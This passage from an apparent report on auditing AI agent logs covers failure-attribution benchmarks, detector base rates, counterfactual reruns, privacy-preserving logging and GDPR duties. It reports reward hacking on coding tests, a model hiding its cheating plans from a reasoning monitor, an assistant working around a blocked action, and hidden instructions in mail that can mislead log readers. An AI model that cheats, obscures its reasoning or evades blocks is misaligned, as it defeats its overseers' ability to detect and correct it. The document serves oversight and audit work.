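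But many of the rules Ana needs are narrow enough to specify. "Pay no more than 60 euros" and "pay only after approval" have clear meanings, and breaking either could cost her money. She can check them without reading formulas. *Verus-SpecGym* turns specifications into programs that accept or reject examples, and an operator could do the same for her rules. The assistant's app could show her that the first rule would allow a payment of 58 euros and refuse one of 61. If she had meant 60 euros including a booking fee, an example with a fee would reveal the misunderstanding.

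For an audit, the most useful property to prove may be that the harness logs every tool call the language model attempts, including calls the harness blocks. Proving this doesn't require anyone to define a harmful email, and it concerns a small piece of code that rarely has to change. With such a harness, the log would contain action 9. An auditor would also need attestation that the operator ran the verified version, and protection against anyone deleting the entry later.

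## Analysing large collections of agent logs

Ana's complaint concerns one run, but her operator will want to know how many other users have had the same problem. If the assistant completes 100,000 similar runs a month and each has ten actions, the month's logs hold a million actions. For *AgentRx*, Barke, Goyal and colleagues (2026) had people locate the critical failure in 170 agent runs, and they took 20 to 24 minutes per run. At 22 minutes per run, one person working full time would need about 18 years to review one month's runs.

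Searching the logs for error messages can miss failures. *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment* (2026) points out that an agent can fail silently, whereas a traditional program throws an error at the point of failure. Ana's run, for example, ended normally, with an appointment booked and an email delivered.

### From a million actions to a finding

An analyst usually narrows the collection in stages to answer a question such as "Did the assistant tell an employer about a user's health when the user hadn't asked it to?"

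1. Software converts the logs to one format, because different agents name and arrange the same fields differently.
2. Ordinary code filters the runs. It might keep only those in which the assistant wrote to an employer, or those in which it wrote again to someone after a block. This is cheap and exact, but it finds only patterns that the analyst thought of and the log recorded.
3. The analyst reads a sample. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) refers to a guide that recommends reading at least 100 traces, noting the first thing that went wrong in each, and grouping the notes into five to ten themes.
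4. A language model answers the question for every remaining run. The analyst should require a step number and a quotation with each "yes", so that a person can check it quickly.
5. Software clusters the answers. It turns each one into a list of numbers, gives similar answers similar numbers, and groups those that lie close together. One cluster might contain emails that the assistant reworded after a block, and another might contain sick notes that users had asked for.
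6. People check a random sample of the flagged runs, and another of the runs that the model passed.

Text in the logs can mislead the model that reads them in stage 4. If a stranger's email in Ana's mailbox contains a hidden instruction, the trace contains it too, so the model shouldn't have tools that would let it carry out the instruction.

The size of a cluster can also be misleading. Pakhomov and Nijkamp (2026), in *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual*, examined 9,199 successful attacks on agents and found that 84.9% had arrived in the responses of online services. But 84.6% of the tasks they had labelled delivered the attack that way, so the high share doesn't show that services are especially dangerous. An operator that finds most leaks in emails likewise has to check what share of all messages were emails.

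Several tools support this work. Docent, from the research organisation Transluce, lets an analyst load a collection of traces and describe a behaviour in words. A language model then searches the traces for that behaviour, and Docent groups the matches and links them to the relevant passages. Inspect Scout works with Inspect, the UK AI Security Institute's software for testing models. It runs scanners, small programs that examine one trace at a time, either by looking for a pattern or by asking a model a question. The analyst can compare a scanner's results with human labels.

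*TraceSIR* (2026) presents a system in which one agent shortens each trace, a second diagnoses what went wrong and a third writes a report across many runs. According to the paper, the reports assume a moderate number of runs, and very large collections may need further ways of combining results.

### Finding the step that went wrong

After finding a bad run, an analyst has to find the mistake that caused it. The benchmark Who&When (2025) contains 184 failed runs in which experts marked the responsible agent and the decisive step, meaning the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the run succeed. Its developers tried three methods, mainly with GPT-4o: having the model read the whole log at once, go through it step by step, or repeatedly choose which half contained the mistake. The best method for naming the agent was right in 53.5% of cases, compared with 14.2% for naming the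 step.

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) is closer to what an auditor would receive, because its traces are in OpenTelemetry's format and a single trace may contain many errors. Experts marked 841 errors in 148 traces, and models had to find each error and name its type. The best of eight models, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored 18.3% on research tasks and 5.0% on programming tasks for getting both the location and the type right. Length was part of the difficulty, as scores tended to fall on longer traces and three of the models couldn't process the programming traces. The longest trace had more than seven million tokens.

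Later methods give the model more than a raw log. AgentRx derives rules from the tools' definitions, the operator's policy and the run so far, checks each step against them, and passes the violations to a model that picks the critical step. In one run, an assistant told a customer that 11 T-shirt options were available. AgentRx generated a rule that recounted the options in the tool's response, and the count didn't match.

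*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) first maps which steps used the results of earlier ones, then follows suspicious results through that map. In one of the paper's examples, an agent retrieved a table of films at step 12, another agent missed one of the films at step 16, and the wrong total appeared at step 19. The map links the three steps, and DeFA correctly identifies step 16 as the source of the error. AgentScope, the system in *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026), locates the failed step and classifies the failure.

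*CatchBench* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) instead tested whether newer models do better without such help. The table gives the share of runs in which each method named exactly the right step. In "plain reading", a model received the run without the added analysis.

| Test | Models | Plain reading | With the added method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 184 runs (Deng and colleagues) | GLM-5.2, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, Qwen3.8-Max | 14.7–17.9% | 48.9–52.7% |
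| Who&When, 126 runs (Zhao and colleagues) | GPT-5.5 | 45.2% | Not tested |
| The same 126 runs | GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5 | 45.2–50.0% | Not tested |
| Four groups of runs (Barke and colleagues) | GPT-5 | 29.9–80.2% | 36.4–82.5% |
| AgentErrata (*Diagnosing with Insights*) | GPT-4o, GPT-5.1 | 2.0–3.6% | 28.4–31.4% |

Newer models do better, but GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 still missed the decisive step in about half of the 126 runs. Those runs are the easier part of Who&When. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) gives the original scores as 25.5% on that part and 8.8% on the harder one, so the newer models improved less than a comparison with 14.2% suggests.

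The same paper warns that the position of the labelled step can inflate scores. If decisive mistakes tend to come early in a benchmark's runs, a program that always picks an early step will score well without reading the logs. The paper therefore reports the gain over such a guess. Short runs also raise scores. The 82.5% in the table comes from cloud-service incidents with a median length of three steps, and plain reading scored 80.2% on the same incidents.

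Plain reading's exact scores understate its usefulness to an auditor. In Deng and colleagues' tests on Who&When, it came within three steps of the right step in 60.9% to 72.8% of runs, compared with 69.0% to 71.7% for DeFA. An auditor who reads the surrounding steps anyway would lose little by using plain reading.

Errors that researchers plant may be easier to find than natural ones. *Who&When Pro* produced 12,326 failed runs by replaying the start of successful runs exactly and then inserting an error at a known step. On 300 of these runs, plain reading found the right step in 68.3% to 71.7% of cases and DeFA in 76.3% to 80.3%. Both did far better than on the original benchmark, possibly because a planted error doesn't fit the steps before it.

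The human labels are also open to dispute. Barke and colleagues look for the first failure that the agent never recovers from, and they describe a run in which the step marked in Who&When was a mistake the agent later corrected. In Ana's case, one analyst might blame action 10, when the assistant put the diagnosis in the text, while another might blame the harness because its response to the block at action 9 didn't include an instruction to ask her. Changing either could have prevented the disclosure.

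Some systems let the model investigate a failure as well as read the log. AutoTriage, from *Verifying the Verifiers*, can run code and tests in an isolated environment to find out why a programming agent failed. With GPT-5.2 Codex, its agreement with human labels reached 0.833 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, compared with 0.929 between people. Weaker models too often blamed a defect in the task when the agent was at fault. Errors in the same direction don't cancel out over many runs, so an operator using such a model could wrongly conclude that its users write unclear requests.

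A small model can analyse agent logs better than a larger one. *AgenTracer* presents a small model, trained on failed runs, that outperformed Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet on the Who&When benchmark by up to 18.18%. An operator could run a model of that size on its own machines and avoid sending users' mail to another company.

### When violations are rare

These benchmarks start from runs already known to have failed, but in the operator's collection nearly every run is fine, and Ana's would probably count as a success because she got her appointment. Telling good runs from bad ones can be hard. Zhao and colleagues tested methods that use features such as a run's length and the links between its steps. On 660 customer-service runs, the best score for separating failures from successes was 0.665, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

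Even a much better detector produces mostly false alarms when violations are rare. Suppose 100 of the 100,000 runs contain a disclosure like Ana's, and a detector catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 1% of the rest:

$$0.90 \times 100 = 90 \qquad\qquad 0.01 \times 99{,}900 = 999$$

The operator gets 1,089 flagged runs, of which 90 are real. In general, if $p$ is the share of runs with a violation, $s$ the share of violations that the detector catches and $f$ the share of harmless runs that it flags, the share of flags that are real is:

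$$\frac{ps}{ps + (1-p)f} = \frac{0.001 \times 0.90}{0.001 \times 0.90 + 0.999 \times 0.01} \approx 8.3\%$$

At 22 minutes per run, people would need about 400 hours to check all the flagged runs. A second check can greatly reduce this time. Suppose a different model rereads the flagged runs, confirms 90% of the real violations and wrongly confirms 5% of the false alarms. People would then have only 81 violations and 50 false alarms to check.

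This works only if the two checks make different mistakes. If the detector flags every email containing the word "appointment" as a health disclosure, a second model with the same tendency might confirm half the false alarms. Filtering the runs before the detector sees them can also help. Suppose the operator first selects 5,000 runs in which the assistant wrote to someone again after a block, and these contain 80 of the violations.

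| Procedure | Violations found | False alarms | Share of flags that are real | Hours of human checking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detector on all runs | 90 | 999 | 8% | 399 |
| Detector, then an independent second check | 81 | 50 | 62% | 48 |
| Detector, then a check with similar weaknesses | 81 | 500 | 14% | 213 |
| Filter, then detector | 72 | 49 | 59% | 44 |

Each extra stage also loses some real cases. The filter misses every user whose diagnosis went out in the first email, because no block came before it. An operator that wants to warn everyone affected might therefore accept 400 hours of checking, while one that only wants enough examples to fix the fault could use the filter.

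It is cheaper to read every run once and save closer analysis for the flagged ones. Barke and colleagues put the cost per run at 5 cents for having GPT-5 simply read it and 18 cents for using a version of AgentRx. At those rates, reading all 100,000 runs would cost $5,000, and applying AgentRx to the 1,089 flagged runs would add about $200. Longer runs would cost more. Theirs averaged between roughly 5,000 and 16,000 tokens, and the traces in TRAIL are many times longer.

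Random sampling answers a different need. A random sample of 1,000 runs would take people about 370 hours to read and contain one violation on average, with a 37% chance of containing none:

$$(1 - 0.001)^{1000} \approx 0.37$$

If the sample contains no violations, the operator can only conclude with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 0.3%, so the 100,000 runs could still include about 300 violations. Sampling is much more useful after the detector has run. If people check 200 of the flagged runs and find 17 real violations, the operator can estimate that the flagged runs contain roughly 60 to 140 in total.

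The violations that the detector missed are harder to count. Here there are ten among the 98,911 unflagged runs, so a sample of 1,000 would probably contain none. The operator could plant 50 known violations in copies of real runs and see how many the detector finds. If it finds 45, its true detection rate for violations like those is probably between 78% and 97%.

Planted cases can also be too easy to detect. Zhao and colleagues inserted faults into real runs and found that one kind of insertion left a mark that a simple program could detect perfectly, so they did not count results on those runs as evidence about the methods. An operator whose planted emails all have the same wording could have the same problem and greatly overestimate how well its detector works.

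### Testing a cause by running it again

Even a correct label may not identify a cause. If an analyst finds that most disclosures came after a block, the blocks may have prompted them, or both may be common when a referral letter is in the mailbox. Pakhomov and Nijkamp argue that nobody can settle this by reading finished transcripts. They propose restoring the agent to the moment before the disputed action, changing only the part of its history that might have caused the action, and letting the agent continue.

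In Ana's case, the operator could restore the run just after action 9, in a copy of the system that can't send real mail, and continue it 40 times. Twenty runs would keep the original error message, and the other 20 would use one that tells the assistant to ask Ana first. If the assistant names the diagnosis in 16 runs with the old message and 2 with the new one, the message clearly affects whether it discloses the diagnosis.

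Pakhomov and Nijkamp describe four kinds of change:

| Change to the history | Version for Ana's run |
|---|---|
| Repair an error | Replace the error message with a correct instruction |
| Attribute the same text to a different source | Present the letter's text as coming from Ana instead of a tool |
| Substitute harmless text of the same length | Replace the letter with a newsletter |
| Insert an error | Add a block to a run that had none |

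In one cited study of the second kind, researchers took false claims from a model's own reasoning and presented them, word for word, as coming from a user, a tool or memory. Models then explicitly corrected the claims 23 to 93 percentage points more often than when the claims appeared in their own reasoning. A person reading only the original transcripts would have seen an uncorrected error, but not how much its source affected whether the model corrected it.

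A restored run can differ from the original if the saved state is incomplete. Pakhomov and Nijkamp saved a simulated environment at 24 points and restored five copies from each. The copies from each point always agreed with one another, but they differed from the original run at 9 points when tools failed at random 5% of the time, and at 20 points when tools failed 20% of the time. The saved state omitted the program's position in its sequence of random numbers. When Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored that position too, every copy matched the original.

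Comparing the copies only with one another would have missed the fault, and so would comparing final scores, which never differed. Several systems rerun agents from a chosen step, but Pakhomov and Nijkamp found none that reports how closely its restored runs match the originals. An operator that rents its model over the internet may be unable to repeat a run exactly, and would then have to compare rates over many continuations. It also needs the original model version, which the provider may have withdrawn by the time Ana complains.

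### The model's written reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, and this text could help explain why the assistant put the diagnosis in Ana's email. If the assistant wrote that it would do so because the attachment had been blocked, it was working around the rule, and the harness needs to handle blocks differently. If it wrote that a manager needs a reason for an absence, it misjudged what the manager should know, and it needs clearer instructions about privacy.

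An agent's reasoning can also help detect misconduct. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga et al., 2025) studied an OpenAI model that had learned to cheat on programming tests. A second model caught about 95% of two common kinds of cheating when it could read the reasoning, and about 60% when it saw only the actions.

But written reasoning may leave out what influenced the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues tested this in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025) by asking models the same questions with and without a hint. When a hint changed a model's answer, they checked whether its reasoning mentioned the hint. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning did so in 25% of these cases and DeepSeek R1's in 39%. So if the assistant's reasoning doesn't mention a hidden instruction in Ana's mail, that is only weak evidence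 that the instruction had no influence.

Training can make a model's written reasoning less reliable. When Baker and colleagues penalised a model for writing about its plans to cheat, it learned to hide them and kept cheating. An innocent explanation is therefore weaker evidence than an incriminating one, especially if developers have trained the model on what its reasoning should look like.

These measurements also don't carry over from one model to the next. OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its newest model's written reasoning was less dependable as evidence than that of earlier models. An auditor needs to know which model version produced the reasoning, and whether the log holds all of it or only a summary, since some providers don't release the full version. If the reasoning suggests a cause, such as the block at action 9, the operator can test it by changing that part of the history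 and rerunning the assistant.

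## Personal data inside the audit trail

To settle Ana's complaint, an auditor needs the text of both emails, the referral letter and perhaps the assistant's written reasoning. A log that keeps all of this is another copy of her diagnosis. It also holds data about people who have never used the assistant:

| Action | Whose data a full log holds |
|---|---|
| 1: calendar | Ana and everyone she is due to meet |
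| 2: mail search | Ana and anyone whose mail matches the search |
| 3: referral letter | Ana and her doctor |
| 9 and 10: emails | Ana and her manager |

Ana accepted the operator's terms, but her doctor, correspondents and manager never agreed to any. Chan and colleagues warn that if agents take over a wide range of activities, information about the agents may amount to information about their users. That information may also be easier to collect because so much of it passes through one company.

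Several techniques reduce what a log reveals, but each makes some audit questions harder or impossible to decide.

### Guessing what a hash hides

Sharif's log format stores hashes instead of raw inputs and outputs, but anyone can hash a list of guesses and compare the results. If an entry contains the plain hash of Ana's date of birth, a reader can hash every day of the past century and look for a match. A laptop that computes a million hashes per second would check all of these roughly 36,500 dates in less than 0.04 seconds.

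A whole email is harder to guess unless the reader already knows most of it. For example, an assistant might use the same wording for every sick note and change only the name of the condition. An engineer who knows the wording, recipient and subject could then try a list of 10,000 conditions in a hundredth of a second.

Kühlewind and Birkholz want to let operators register only a hash of a conversation in a transparency log and keep the text elsewhere. They point out that even a hash-only entry reveals when an interaction took place. If the hash is plain, someone could also guess the text and check the guess by hashing it.

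### Commitments

An operator can prevent guessing by adding a long random value, called a salt:

$$c = H(r \,\|\, m)$$

Here $m$ is the text and $r$ is the salt. The log contains only $c$, which is called a commitment, and the operator keeps $m$ and $r$ in a separate store. To test a guess about the text, a reader would also have to guess the salt, and a 128-bit salt has about $3.4 \times 10^{38}$ possible values. An auditor who receives $m$ and $r$ can recompute $c$, and the operator can't feasibly find a different text that produces the same $c$.

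The salt has to stay secret. Websites often store password salts next to the hashes, but a reader who had the salt here could find a date of birth by trying at most 36,500 values. Each entry also needs its own salt. Otherwise, identical texts would have identical commitments, and a reader could see that Ana had sent the same note twice.

The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data protection authorities, has considered these methods for blockchains, which are append-only logs copied across many computers. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2025 on processing of personal data through blockchain technologies* (2026) treat plain hashes as generally insufficient to protect personal data on a public blockchain. They accept salted hashes and commitments as ways to reduce the risk. They prefer "perfectly hiding" commitments, which reveal nothing once someone has deleted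 the text and the random value. One such scheme, the Pedersen commitment, works with numbers in a large mathematical group:

$$C = g^{m} h^{r}, \qquad h = g^{x}$$

The values $g$ and $h$ are public, and nobody should know $x$. For any other text $m'$, there is a random value that gives the same commitment:

$$r' = r + \frac{m - m'}{x}$$

Even someone with unlimited computing power therefore can't work out which text the operator committed to. But anyone who learns $x$ can compute $r'$ and open an old commitment to a different text, so if the mathematics behind a Pedersen commitment fails, the operator may be able to lie about what the assistant wrote. With a hash commitment, a similar failure may instead let an outsider read Ana's diagnosis. No commitment scheme can prevent both against an attacker with unlimited computing power.

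An auditor who has both the text and the salt can answer any question about the email's content. Once either is deleted, the auditor can't tell whether the email named the diagnosis unless the mail provider or the manager still has a copy. An operator that doesn't want to show an email could also claim to have lost the salt, so a second party should hold a copy of the salt.

### Hiding single fields

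An auditor rarely needs every field in an audit trail entry. But if the operator signs the entry as one block of text, the auditor can't check the signature after a line is blacked out. The operator can instead commit to each field separately and sign the list of commitments, as in selective disclosure for credentials, then reveal only the fields the auditor needs.

| Hidden field | Question the auditor can no longer decide |
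|---|---|
| Body of the email | Did it name the diagnosis? |
| Recipient | Did it go to her employer? |
| Amount paid | Did the payment stay within 60 euros? |
| Who approved | Did Ana approve, or someone else? |

Cryptography can make the payment checkable again. The operator can use a range proof, a kind of zero-knowledge proof, to show that the number in a Pedersen commitment is at most 60 without revealing the number. No comparable proof exists for the rule "no more than her manager needs to know", because it has no exact definition.

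The operator could also hide the message body and show only the label "health data". The auditor could then apply a rule against sending health data to employers, but would have to accept somebody else's judgement that the label fits the text. Software that removes names and diagnoses might still leave "the problem with her knee" in place. The recipient's address could identify her employer even if the software removed the manager's name.

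### Erasing from an append-only log

People in the EU can ask a company to erase their data, but deleting an entry breaks a hash chain. An operator can get around this by encrypting each entry with its own key $k_i$ and building the chain from the encrypted text:

$$h_i = H\big(\mathrm{Enc}_{k_i}(m_i) \,\|\, h_{i-1}\big)$$

To erase entry 10, the operator destroys $k_{10}$. The encrypted text stays where it was, so the chain still passes every check, but nobody can read the email.

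This works only if the operator destroys every copy of the key, including those in backups, and it can't prove this to Ana. The EDPB adds that the key may have leaked before the operator destroyed it, and that even good encryption will eventually become breakable if a blockchain keeps the data indefinitely. It advises against putting personal data on a blockchain in readable, encrypted or hashed form, because the data is then hard to erase or correct. The EDPB recommends another tool for logs that don't need a blockchain's strong protection against changes.

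The advice is stricter than Ana's operator needs, because many independent parties may hold copies of a blockchain, while the operator may hold the only copy of its log. If the log's chain covers a hash of the encrypted text instead of the encrypted text itself, the operator can delete that text too. Parts of the guidelines don't apply to blockchains that a single organisation runs for itself, so the guidelines apply to an ordinary audit log only by analogy.

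Erasure is harder when an entry concerns several people. If the manager asks the operator to erase the email, destroying its key would also destroy Ana's evidence. If each field has its own key, the operator can erase the manager's address and keep the rest, but this doesn't help when a single sentence is about both him and Ana.

Once the key is gone, an auditor can't determine what the entry contained, but can still see the number, order and times of the entries. If the operator stores the outcome of each call outside the encrypted part, the auditor can also see that the harness blocked action 9, which reveals little about Ana's health.

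Sharif's format handles erasure differently. It replaces an erased entry with a "tombstone" that keeps the original identifier, time and type of action but changes the outcome to "success". Action 9 would then appear as "success" instead of "denied", so an auditor couldn't tell whether the assistant had ignored a block.

The tombstone also keeps the plain hash of the original entry so that software checking the chain can accept the change. Someone who can reconstruct the rest of the entry could test guesses about the erased part against that hash, so Sharif's claim that a tombstone removes all personal data is too strong.

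Tombstones could also help an operator hide evidence. The next entry already contains the hash that a tombstone needs, so anyone who can write to the log could replace an inconvenient entry with a tombstone and make it look like a legitimate erasure. An auditor should ask to see the erasure request, or a tombstone signed by someone outside the operator's organization.

### Keeping the log with the user

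Another option is to let Ana hold the log or the only key to it. The encrypted receipts in Sello, Figuera's protocol, work this way. They use plain hashes, but outsiders can't test guesses against the hashes because those are inside the encrypted part.

If Ana loses her private key, she can never read her past receipts again. Figuera defers backup keys to later versions. A backup held by the operator would remove much of the protection, while one held by a friend or a bank would give Ana another party to trust.

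Ana's control also weakens the log as evidence against her. If she had sent her manager a rude email and blamed the assistant, she could refuse to decrypt the entries that disprove her story. A commitment in an outside log would stop her from altering those entries, but if she kept them encrypted, nobody could tell who wrote the email. The operator also couldn't count how many other users had the same problem unless they all agreed to share their logs.

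### Splitting access

Chan and colleagues propose limiting access by level of detail and number of records. An investigator might receive only statistics, records without names, or identifiable records. The investigator might see every record, those that match an approved search, or only particular ones requested for a compelling reason. Access to identifiable records could require approval from a third party.

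Secret sharing can enforce such an approval. Suppose Ana, the operator and an ombudsman should be able to open her log if any two of them agree. Software chooses a random number $a$ and hides the key $k$ in a straight line:

$$f(x) = k + ax \pmod p$$

where $p$ is a prime number larger than the key. Ana receives $f(1)$, the operator $f(2)$ and the ombudsman $f(3)$. Two points determine a line, so any two of the three can calculate $k$. For example, Ana and the operator can compute:

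$$k = 2f(1) - f(2) \pmod p$$

Every possible key fits some line through a single point, so one share reveals nothing about $k$. The ombudsman can open the log with Ana if the operator refuses, or with the operator if Ana is hiding something.

The arrangement assumes that the operator doesn't keep a readable copy. The harness handles the referral letter in readable form during the run, so the operator could store a copy elsewhere, and the secret sharing would not reveal this. Software attestation could help.

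If two of the three cooperate, an auditor can decide as much as with an ordinary log. But the operator loses routine analysis, because it can't scan 100,000 runs for disclosures like Ana's without 100,000 approvals. Cases that nobody complains about may therefore never be discovered.

### Counting without reading individual runs

An operator that only wants to know how common a problem is may not need anyone to read individual runs. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe a system that Anthropic built to study how people use its assistant, Claude:

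1. A model summarises each conversation, with instructions to leave out private details.
2. Software groups similar summaries.
3. A model writes a title and description for each group, again without private details.
4. The system drops groups with too few users or conversations.
5. A model checks the remaining descriptions for private information before analysts see them.

In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations with known topics, Clio assigned 94% to the right topic. An operator could apply the same method to agent logs and might find a group called "sick notes that mention a diagnosis".

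Dropping small groups protects users, but it can hide rare violations. If 100 of 100,000 runs contain a disclosure like Ana's and the minimum group size is 200 users, the disclosures won't appear as a group of their own. The models in Clio also have to read the original conversations, so the operator has to keep those conversations at least until the analysis is finished. The protection relies on the models following their instructions, and no mathematical guarantee limits what a description could reveal.

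Differential privacy, which Chan and colleagues suggest for summary statistics, provides such a limit. It adds random noise so that a result is almost as likely with Ana's data as without it. For two collections $D$ and $D'$ that differ only in one user's data, and any set of possible results $S$:

$$\Pr[M(D) \in S] \leq e^{\varepsilon} \Pr[M(D') \in S]$$

Here $M$ is the noisy calculation and $\varepsilon$ sets the strength of the protection. If $\varepsilon = 0.5$, no result is more than about 1.65 times as likely with Ana's data as without it. Suppose the operator counts how many users had their diagnosis disclosed and adds noise from the Laplace distribution, the usual choice. The published number will be within 6 of the true one about 95% of the time, which is close enough to be useful if the true count is 100.

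The operator can't use such a number to settle Ana's own complaint, because the noise is meant to prevent anyone from working out whether she is among the 100. It still needs individual records for complaints, but it may be able to delete them sooner if it no longer needs them for statistics.

### What the GDPR requires

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives Ana's operator reasons both to keep records and to delete them. Data minimisation limits the operator to the data it needs for a specific purpose, and storage limitation requires it to delete or anonymise the data once that purpose has ended. But accountability requires the operator to show that it followed the rules, which is difficult without records.

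These duties are compatible if the operator states a specific purpose for each field. "To settle complaints made within three months" could justify keeping the text of an email for three months, while tax law might require keeping the payment record much longer. "In case we need it" is too vague. The EDPB also wants a retention period for each piece of data. It doesn't accept the lifetime of a blockchain as the default period, or technical impossibility as an excuse for breaking the rules.

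Ana's diagnosis is health data, so the operator also needs one of the special grounds in Article 9, such as her explicit consent. Her consent doesn't cover the manager's data, so the operator needs a separate legal basis for that. The GDPR exempts purely personal activities, so it may not apply to Ana, but the exemption doesn't cover the company that provides her assistant.

Replacing the names in a log with codes is called pseudonymisation. The GDPR still applies to the operator's handling of the log, because the operator can link the codes to people. This can differ for an outside auditor. The leading case arose from the failure of a Spanish bank, Banco Popular. The Single Resolution Board, the EU body that handles failing banks, collected comments from former shareholders and creditors and sent some of the comments to the auditing firm Deloitte, with codes in place of names. Several people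 complained that the board hadn't told them about Deloitte.

In the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Judgment of the Court in Case C-413/23 P* (2025), known as *EDPS v SRB*, the court decided three points that matter for audit logs:

- Pseudonymised data isn't personal data for everyone in every case. If a recipient has no realistic way to identify the people, it may not be personal data for that recipient.
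- A personal opinion relates to the person who expressed it, without any further examination of its content or purpose.
- The duty to inform people depends on what the organisation collecting the data knows, and applies before it passes the data on.

The case concerned the separate data protection regulation for EU institutions, which defines personal data and pseudonymisation in the same way as the GDPR. The law firm Baker Botts' *CJEU Clarifies Requirements and Definition of Pseudonymisation* explains that the judgment therefore also matters for private companies.

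Ana's operator should therefore tell her that auditors may receive her data, even if they will see only codes. A log entry with a hash, a time and "email tool" might not be personal data for an auditor who has no key. The full email probably would be personal data, because it contains the manager's address and details of Ana's appointment. If the manager replied with a remark about her absences, his opinion would be his personal data as well as hers.

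The EDPB treats a salted hash as personal data while someone still holds the original data and the salt. Once both are deleted, it accepts that the hash should no longer be linkable to the data, if nobody has leaked the salt or broken the method. *EDPB Publishes New Guidance on Blockchain, Anonymisation and Web Scraping for AI* (2026), by the law firm Gornitzky, reports that the EDPB opened a consultation on draft anonymisation guidelines in 2026. These may clarify where anonymisation begins.

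If Ana uses her right to erasure to have the operator delete everything about her diagnosis, she may lose the evidence for her complaint. Article 17 lets a company refuse erasure where it needs the data for legal claims, but a company that expects to lose the claim has little reason to refuse. Under Article 18, Ana can instead ask the operator to stop using the data but keep it for her claim.

An append-only log can usually handle corrections. The EDPB accepts that a later entry may sometimes correct an earlier one while the original stays in place. If the assistant sent the wrong diagnosis, the original entry still accurately records what it sent, and an auditor needs both that entry and the correction.

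### Logging duties in the AI Act

The EU AI Act separately requires logging, but only for high-risk systems. Article 12 requires these systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Articles 19 and 26 require providers and deployers to keep the logs under their control for an appropriate period of at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, provides otherwise. Sharif's draft attributes the six-month minimum to Article 12 and recommends keeping high-risk systems' logs for 12 months.

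None of these duties applied in December 2026. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them, as The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They now start on 2 December 2027 for high-risk uses listed in the Act and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as machinery. Sharif's draft still gives the earlier starting date of August 2026.

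Many personal assistants will remain outside them even then. The Act classifies systems mainly by their intended use, and its high-risk list covers areas such as recruitment, education, credit scoring and policing. Booking physiotherapy and writing to a manager aren't on it. An assistant that Ana's employer used to evaluate staff could be high-risk, because the list includes monitoring and evaluating workers. Ana isn't a deployer under the Act when she uses the assistant privately, so Article 26 wouldn't require her to keep logs.

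Where the duties apply, Article 12 requires logs to record events that help identify risks and monitor the system. It doesn't specifically require every log to contain the text of an email or a user's approval.

### Guidance on agents

Data protection authorities have begun to apply their existing rules to agents. In January 2026, the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) published a report on agentic AI, which is an early assessment rather than formal guidance. The ICO stresses that organisations remain responsible for what their agents do with personal data, and warns against defining an agent's purposes so broadly that it can use more data than it needs. The same warning applies to a log that an operator keeps for "improving the service".

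The Spanish authority, AEPD, followed in February 2026 with guidance on agentic AI and data protection. It emphasizes the agent's memory, which can carry personal data from one task into another. Memory and audit logs need different limits. If the agent can search its own audit log, Ana's referral letter could turn up in a later message, so the operator should keep the log where the agent can't read it.

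Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI*, which its Infocomm Media Development Authority published in January 2026, covers agents more generally. It recommends that organisations limit risks in advance, keep people accountable, use technical controls and help users act responsibly. The framework is voluntary, so an operator that follows it must still check its logs against data protection law.

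### Who may read the log

Who can read the log matters as much as what it contains. If Ana's employer provides the assistant, the employer's administrators may be able to export the log. Her manager could then learn more from the investigation than from the email, because the log contains the whole referral letter. An outside auditor could read the entries instead and report only whether the assistant broke a rule. Even that report reveals that the email contained health data, so Ana should see the report before her employer does.

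The operator's engineers need some access to find faults, and the company that supplies the language model may also hold the text that the assistant sent to it. Operators can ask model providers not to store this text. Chan and colleagues found such arrangements for some business customers in 2024, though they note that Google still kept logs for 72 hours under its arrangement. Once the provider has deleted its logs, an auditor can't use them to check the operator's records.

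The operator should also record who reads the audit log. In *J.M. v Pankki S* (2023), a bank customer wanted to know who had looked at his data. The Court of Justice held that people are entitled to learn when and why someone consulted their data, but usually not which employee did so. Ana could use this right to find out whether anyone had opened her referral letter during the audit.

Courts can override an operator's deletion schedule. In May 2025, a US court hearing *The New York Times*' copyright case against OpenAI ordered the company to preserve ChatGPT conversations it would otherwise have deleted. That duty ended in September 2025, but the court later ordered OpenAI to hand over 20 million conversations with identifying details removed. Most of the users were not involved in the dispute. An operator can avoid such orders only for data it never collected or has already deleted.

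The EU Court of Justice held in *Norra Stockholm Bygg* (2023) that a court ordering a company to produce records has to consider the interests of the people named in them. The case was a dispute over a building contract in which one side wanted to see the other's staff register. If Ana sued her operator, the court could apply the same reasoning and order it to produce only the entries for her run, with her correspondents' names removed.

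### What users can obtain and understand

Ana can start with the app. ChatGPT and Claude let users download their conversations, but a conversation may not record every tool call. Only a minority of the agents Staufer and colleagues surveyed provide detailed action traces.

If the app doesn't show enough, Ana can request her personal data under Article 15 of the GDPR. The operator normally has one month to reply and can extend this by two months for complex or numerous requests. She is entitled to a copy of her data, but the copy mustn't harm other people's rights, so the operator may remove details about her correspondents. The manager can also make a request, which should give him the data about himself but not Ana's referral letter.

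If the operator deletes email texts after 30 days and takes a month to answer her request, the text could disappear before she sees it. She should therefore ask the operator to preserve the run at the same time as she makes the request.

A complete copy may still be hard to use. Borem, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *Data Subjects' Reactions to Exercising Their Right of Access*, had 33 people explore their own data from Amazon, Facebook, Google, Spotify or Uber. The participants wanted to know what the companies collected and how they used it, but often couldn't find the answers in the files. Many then wanted the company to delete only some of their data, which requires more precise controls than a single "delete" button.

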